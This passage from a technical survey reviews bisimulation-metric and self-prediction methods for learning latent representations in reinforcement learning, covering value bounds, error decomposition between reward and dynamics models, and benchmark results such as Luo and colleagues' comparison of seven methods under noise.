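When $h(z) = Qz$, planning in the latent space gives the same value and plan as planning in the true variables, for any cost that rotation does not change. Read literally, this covers only costs that depend on the length of $z$, but it extends to the distance from a goal if the agent encodes the goal too, because $Q$ preserves distances. In the value bounds, perfect recovery removes the transition error caused by lost information, but the errors of the learned transition and reward functions remain. The planning theorem assumes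 that the transitions are exact.

This guarantee has nearly the opposite aim to bisimulation. LeJEPA has to recover every variable, including those that describe the background, so two bisimilar observations can be far apart in the latent space. If the encoder has fewer outputs than there are variables, it keeps only some of them, and the loss does not favour the ones that affect reward.

LeWorldModel uses the same Gaussian penalty, but Singh found its latent distances unreliable even though a linear function recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. The theorem does not cover that case because the model has 192 outputs and the position has only two coordinates. The squared distance also includes differences along all the directions that do not encode position.

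Klindt and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process, the encoder's outputs explained up to 95 percent of the variance in the angles, and straight lines in the latent space gave nearly optimal movements. With trajectories from a trained policy, a linear function of the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the encoder's outputs, and the movements were longer. An agent that improves its policy can therefore collect data that no longer meets the guarantee's conditions.

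### Dividing the error between dynamics and reward

Dreamer and TD-MPC learn a reward model as well as a dynamics model, often from the same data. Timor and colleagues separate the two sources of error for a deterministic process. If the worst-case errors are $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, the true and imagined returns of a policy differ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

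where $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the dynamics and the policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_r = 1$, $L_f = 0.9$ and $L_\pi = 0.05$, the reward error has a factor of 100 and the dynamics error a factor of about 1,600.

How much data to collect for each model also depends on how fast its error falls as data is added. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that the mean squared reward error fell almost in proportion to the number of samples, with an exponent of 0.96, while the exponent for the dynamics error was only 0.11. Halving the reward error took about twice as much data, but halving the dynamics error would take about 545 times as much.

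Their optimal split gives each model money in proportion to its exponent times its current share of the bound. If both shares are equal, the reward model should get nearly nine times as much as the dynamics model, because its error is much cheaper to reduce. As the reward error shrinks, spending shifts to the dynamics model.

Random errors in reward labels matter less than systematic ones. Timor and colleagues prove that zero-mean noise leaves the policy gradient correct on average. They also prove that averaging over more trajectories reduces the variance added by the noise but cannot remove the effect of a biased reward. A learned reward model makes the same error every time the policy visits a given state, so its errors are systematic.

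They also connect the Lipschitz constants to temporal straightening, a loss that penalises bends in latent trajectories. If the latent step $f(z) - z$ changes slowly with $z$, trajectories are nearly straight. The converse does not hold, so a low straightening loss does not limit $K_P$. For example, a model that doubles every latent vector at each step produces straight trajectories but also doubles every distance.

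Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, divide the error in a similar way for agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which one to run. If a model simulates a run in $H$ stages, with a total variation error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ per stage and an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ in scoring the result, the expected loss from its choice is at most

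$$2\big(\min\{1, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\} + \varepsilon_{\text{eval}}\big)$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that predicts the score directly, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_w$, loses at most $2\varepsilon_w$.

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one program succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no outputs, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for the better program and 0.9 for the worse one. A model that can use only one probability per program for all eleven outputs fits 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one, so choosing the program with the higher predicted chance of success always selects the worse one. Fitting the same model only to success leads to the better choice. A world model with limited capacity that predicts thousands of pixels and one reward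 could similarly lose accuracy on the reward in order to fit the pixels.

In tests on 12,438 pairs of programs, a model trained to predict the winner directly was right 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models. The direct model had an advantage because it was trained on 5,000 other pairs from the same 26 tasks.

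## What experiments have measured

Most experiments on learned bisimulation metrics measure return, the total reward that an agent collects. A few also measure how well the encoder ignores noise. Neither quantity appears in the value bounds. The 2004 grid experiment could compare a bound with the true error because the process was small and fully known.

### Early results

Gelada and colleagues first tested DeepMDP on DonutWorld, where an agent runs around a ring-shaped track and sees it as small greyscale images. Distances in DeepMDP's latent space followed the agent's position on the track more closely than those in an autoencoder's latent space. They then added the reward and transition losses to an existing Atari agent, and its scores rose substantially overall. The losses only shaped the encoder, and the agent did not plan with the latent model, so the scores provide little evidence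 about how accurate the model's values are.

The 2020 paper on DBC reported higher returns than DeepMDP and image-reconstruction methods on simulated control tasks with natural video in the background. In a driving simulation, DBC succeeded in 24 percent of attempts, DeepMDP in 17 percent, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which has no separate representation loss, in 12 percent. If each method had made 100 attempts, the gap between DBC and DeepMDP would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

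### Seven methods under the same conditions

Luo and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025, with seven methods that all choose actions with SAC. Five of them train a metric: DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and DBC-normed, which is DBC with the norm constraint but without intrinsic rewards or inverse dynamics. The other two are SAC alone and DeepMDP, which adds reward and transition losses that they call reward prediction and self-prediction.

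The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots and simple mechanical systems. In 20 tasks, the agent sees a list of numbers, such as joint angles, mixed with irrelevant random numbers. In the other 14, it sees images in which the background takes up 93 to nearly 100 percent of the pixels. Varying the noise gave 370 configurations, each run with 12 random seeds if the agent saw numbers and five if it saw images. Returns range from 0 to 1,000, and the reported scores are averages at around two million steps.

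DBC consistently ranked last. SimSR did best on most state-based tasks and RAP on most image-based tasks. SAC and DeepMDP performed well on both kinds of task, although earlier papers had often left them out of their comparisons. A 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues had already found that a simple baseline with DeepMDP's two losses beat DBC on tasks with visual distractions.

The methods differed most when the noise was strong. With 32 noise variables, raising their standard deviation from 0.2 to 8 cut SAC's return on a sparse-reward pole swing-up from 824 to 0, while SimSR's stayed at about 840. On a walking task, DBC's return fell from 443 to 116, while DBC-normed's fell only from 964 to 955. This agrees with the earlier finding that controlling the scale of the latent space can greatly improve DBC, although DBC and DBC-normed also calculate transition distances slightly differently.

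Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test for image-based methods, were not much harder than clean backgrounds for SAC and DeepMDP, and SAC lost little return when tested on new greyscale videos. Colour videos caused a larger drop, and random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting. Every method performed poorly on new images when trained with a single fixed background image.

RAP's lead on image-based tasks is weak evidence that its metric helps. Luo and colleagues ran RAP with the settings from its released code, which multiply the angular part of the latent distance by one millionth. They note that this small weight almost disables metric learning.

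### Layer normalization and self-prediction

SimSR normalizes its latent vectors, but most of the other methods did not in the state-based tasks, so Luo and colleagues tested whether normalization accounted for SimSR's lead. They added layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the coordinates of each latent vector to a standard mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and offset. They used six tasks with a noise standard deviation of 8. The table gives the average return over the six tasks and the return on one of them, in which a walker runs.

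| Method | Six-task average | With layer normalization | Running walker | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 | 635 | 535 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 | 348 | 776 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 | 24 | 343 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 | 629 | 760 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 | 456 | 611 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 | 649 | 662 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 | 761 | 762 |

Adding a normalization layer more than doubled DeepMDP's average, which then matched SimSR's. DeepMDP's average was below SAC's without the layer, so an evaluation that omitted it would have made DeepMDP's losses look harmful.

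DBC and DeepMDP use the same kind of latent model and the same reward-prediction and self-prediction losses. When both use layer normalization, the main difference is DBC's metric loss, and DBC averaged 312 against DeepMDP's 790. DBC-normed and RAP also include both predictive losses, and both scored well below DeepMDP. The metric losses of DBC and its close relatives therefore seem to have hurt performance overall in these tasks.

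SimSR also includes a self-prediction loss. When Luo and colleagues stopped that loss from training the encoder, SimSR's performance on noisy state-based tasks dropped sharply. Most of SimSR's advantage therefore seems to come from combining self-prediction with normalization, as DeepMDP does when it has a normalization layer.

SimSR's results are also hard to attribute to an accurate metric. Its latent distance cannot exceed 2, but the largest possible bisimulation distance in these experiments is 100, 200 or 400, depending on how many simulator steps each action lasts. SimSR, the best method on the state-based tasks, can therefore have a very large metric-learning error.

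### The denoising factor

Luo and colleagues also measured whether encoders ignore noise. They take an observation that the agent meets under its current policy and generate 16 positive examples, which have the same task-relevant state but fresh noise. They then draw 16 negative examples at random from the policy's observations. Let Pos be the average latent distance from an observation to its positive examples, and Neg the average distance to its negative examples. The denoising factor is

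$$\mathrm{DF} = \frac{\mathrm{Neg} - \mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg} + \mathrm{Pos}}.$$

The factor is 1 if noise has no effect on the encoding, and 0 if fresh noise moves the latent point as far as switching to a random observation does. At 0.5, switching to a random observation moves the point three times as far as fresh noise does.

An encoder can get a perfect score and still discard information the agent needs. In a pole-balancing task, an encoder that recorded only the cart's position would score 1, because noise would not affect its output and different positions would still have different encodings. A value function based on that encoder could be badly wrong.

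A denoising factor near zero does not imply a value error either. An encoder that copies the whole observation loses no information, so a latent model on top of it could predict every value correctly. But if a walker has 24 state variables with variance 1 and there are 32 noise variables with standard deviation 8, Pos is about 64.0 and Neg about 64.4, so this encoder's denoising factor is 0.003.

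### Training an encoder on the metric alone

In most agents several losses train the encoder at once, so the metric loss's contribution can't be determined from return or the denoising factor. To isolate it, Luo and colleagues introduced a setting in which a SAC agent collects data with its own encoder, and a second encoder learns from the same data through the metric loss alone. If the metric needs a transition model, they train one on the second encoder's outputs but block its gradients from reaching that encoder. Every method learns from data collected by the same kind of agent, so differences in the policy do not distort the comparison.

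On the six tasks, the metric losses alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction improved denoising little, and adding a metric loss generally did not improve it. Layer normalization improved denoising substantially for the predictive losses but only modestly for the metric losses. MICo scored low, as expected for a distance that does not assign zero to identical states.

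Self-prediction works better than the DeepMDP theorems guarantee, since small prediction losses do not force bisimilar states together. One likely reason is that the noise variables in these six tasks take new random values at every step. No model can predict them, so the encoder can lower its prediction loss by discarding them. Discarding a fixed or predictable background would not lower the loss in this way. An accurate bisimulation metric would remove both kinds of noise, so metric learning might help more when the distraction is predictable.

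Luo and colleagues tested only continuous control tasks, mostly locomotion, and used SAC as the only base algorithm. They took most of their settings from earlier work on images with clean or greyscale backgrounds and reused them for other kinds of noise. They also standardised some components, removing SimSR's ensemble of transition models and running MICo with smaller networks and a different reward scale than its original code used. Better tuning might change the methods' rankings.

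### Gains reported since 2025

Revising MICo and SimSR to compare state-action pairs improved both. Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the original and revised versions to DrQ-v2, an image-based agent that relies on data augmentation, and tested them on nine control tasks with three seeds. The original MICo and SimSR each did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven tasks. Revised MICo beat plain DrQ-v2 on eight tasks, and revised SimSR did so on all nine. On the harder version of a reaching task, the revision raised MICo's return from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857.

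The DrQ-v2 scores came from an earlier paper that also reported scores for TACO. TACO trains its encoder to predict rewards and to relate current states and actions to future states, but it has no bisimulation loss. TACO's average return was higher than revised MICo's on six of the nine tasks and revised SimSR's on seven, though several gaps were small.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the learned weight $c$ on transition differences, which started at 0.5. With SimSR, $c$ fell steadily on some tasks. Returns improved even though this took $c$ further below the discount factor, where the usual proof of the value bound does not apply.

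Roh and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test of PAMD, the method with an adaptive latent distance. They compared a deterministic version of DBC with and without this distance, using five seeds. With it, the return rose from 350 to 524 for a running cheetah and from 33 to 181 for a hopping robot. Both versions used layer normalization, so normalization does not explain the gain. PAMD also improved on SimSR, by 100 points on the cheetah task and 30 on the hopper.

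These results show that the form of the latent distance affects return, but not whether a metric loss improves on self-prediction, because no version uses the predictive losses without the metric loss. The comparison also does not test the distance alone, because PAMD includes a small extra loss that pushes its matrix away from weighting all directions equally.

The two papers also report very different scores for the same baseline. After a million steps on an image-based task in which a two-link arm swings upright, MICo scored 15 in the PAMD paper and 223 in the paper on the revised metric. The PAMD paper combined MICo with SAC and gave the MICo loss a weight of 0.00001, while the other paper combined it with DrQ-v2. The 208-point difference is larger than most of the improvements that either paper reports.

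*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the collapse of on-policy metrics when rewards are sparse. The method replaces observed rewards in the metric with random samples from a learned Gaussian reward model, so reward differences stay positive even where all true rewards are zero. The agent also receives a bonus based on how its distance from an average state changes from one step to the next.

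The random samples maintain the scale of the latent space, but only differences in the predicted means can show which states differ. Two independent samples with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 differ by 0.113 on average. If the model makes that same prediction in every state, the metric with $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.99$ assigns a distance of 11.3 to every pair of states, including a state paired with itself.

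On six robot-manipulation tasks with three seeds, the method outperformed RAP and five other baselines, with best success rates of 87.9 percent at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4 percent at pushing one back. In mazes without rewards, it explored more of the map than ten other exploration methods, covering 87 percent of one maze compared with 71 percent for the next best. The maze agents received their coordinates directly, so those experiments did not test a learned encoder.

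Liang and colleagues train reward and transition models alongside the metric, much as DeepMDP does. Their main ablation removes the whole representation module, so it does not separate the effect of the metric loss from that of the two predictive losses. In another test, using predicted rewards in the metric worked better than using observed rewards on most of the three tasks.

The fourth method, T2RD (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*), has no bisimulation loss. It splits each encoding into a task-relevant part and a part for visual style. It trains the task-relevant part to predict its own next value and to stay the same when the image's appearance is altered. A further loss trains the model to reconstruct the original image's encoding from the altered image's task-relevant part and the original's style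 part. The policy receives only the task-relevant part.

After training on a fixed background, T2RD had the highest average return in 9 of 15 tests with new colours or video backgrounds. On a pole swing-up with difficult videos, it scored 725, against 544 for the next best method. One of its losses is a form of self-prediction, so the results are consistent with those of Luo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also state a value bound, but it assumes that latent distances are already close to the bisimulation metric, which their losses do not guarantee.

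None of these four papers includes DeepMDP with layer normalization among its main baselines. In Luo and colleagues' tests, layer normalization raised DeepMDP's average by 426 points, so a method can far outperform MICo, SimSR or DBC and still do no better than normalized DeepMDP.

### What return and denoising reveal about a value bound

A measured return can sometimes bound policy loss without a theorem. No policy can score more than 1,000 on a control suite task, so SimSR's return of 999.5 at balancing a pole under heavy noise is at most 0.5 below the best possible average. Its return of 234 on the hopping task is much less informative, because the best achievable return on that task is unknown.

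Return is weak evidence about value error, because DBC, MICo and SimSR never use values from a merged or latent process to choose actions. Their critics learn from real rewards, so an agent can perform well even if its latent distances or latent model would give poor values. Return also cannot test a vacuous bound, because any result is consistent with it.

The denoising experiments come closer to measuring a term in the bounds. If the policy ignores the noise, any latent distance between two observations that differ only in noise is an error. If Pos used the same latent distance as the metric loss, it would be the average metric-learning error over these pairs. The worst-case error in the bound would then be at least as large as Pos.

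With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a Pos of 1 or more would make the bound of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong vacuous. The size of Pos cannot be recovered from the denoising factor, which stays the same when all latent distances are multiplied by 100. Luo and colleagues also calculate the factor with Euclidean distance, whichever distance the method trains. Even the unscaled Pos would give only a lower limit on the error, because it leaves out pairs of states that are not bisimilar.

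None of the benchmark results described here compares a bound's terms with the true value error. Delgrange and colleagues came closest, finding small value gaps but vacuous bounds for discrete latent models, but they tested bounds based on prediction errors. For encoders trained to match a bisimulation metric, the experiments above provide neither the metric-learning error nor the value error it is supposed to limit.
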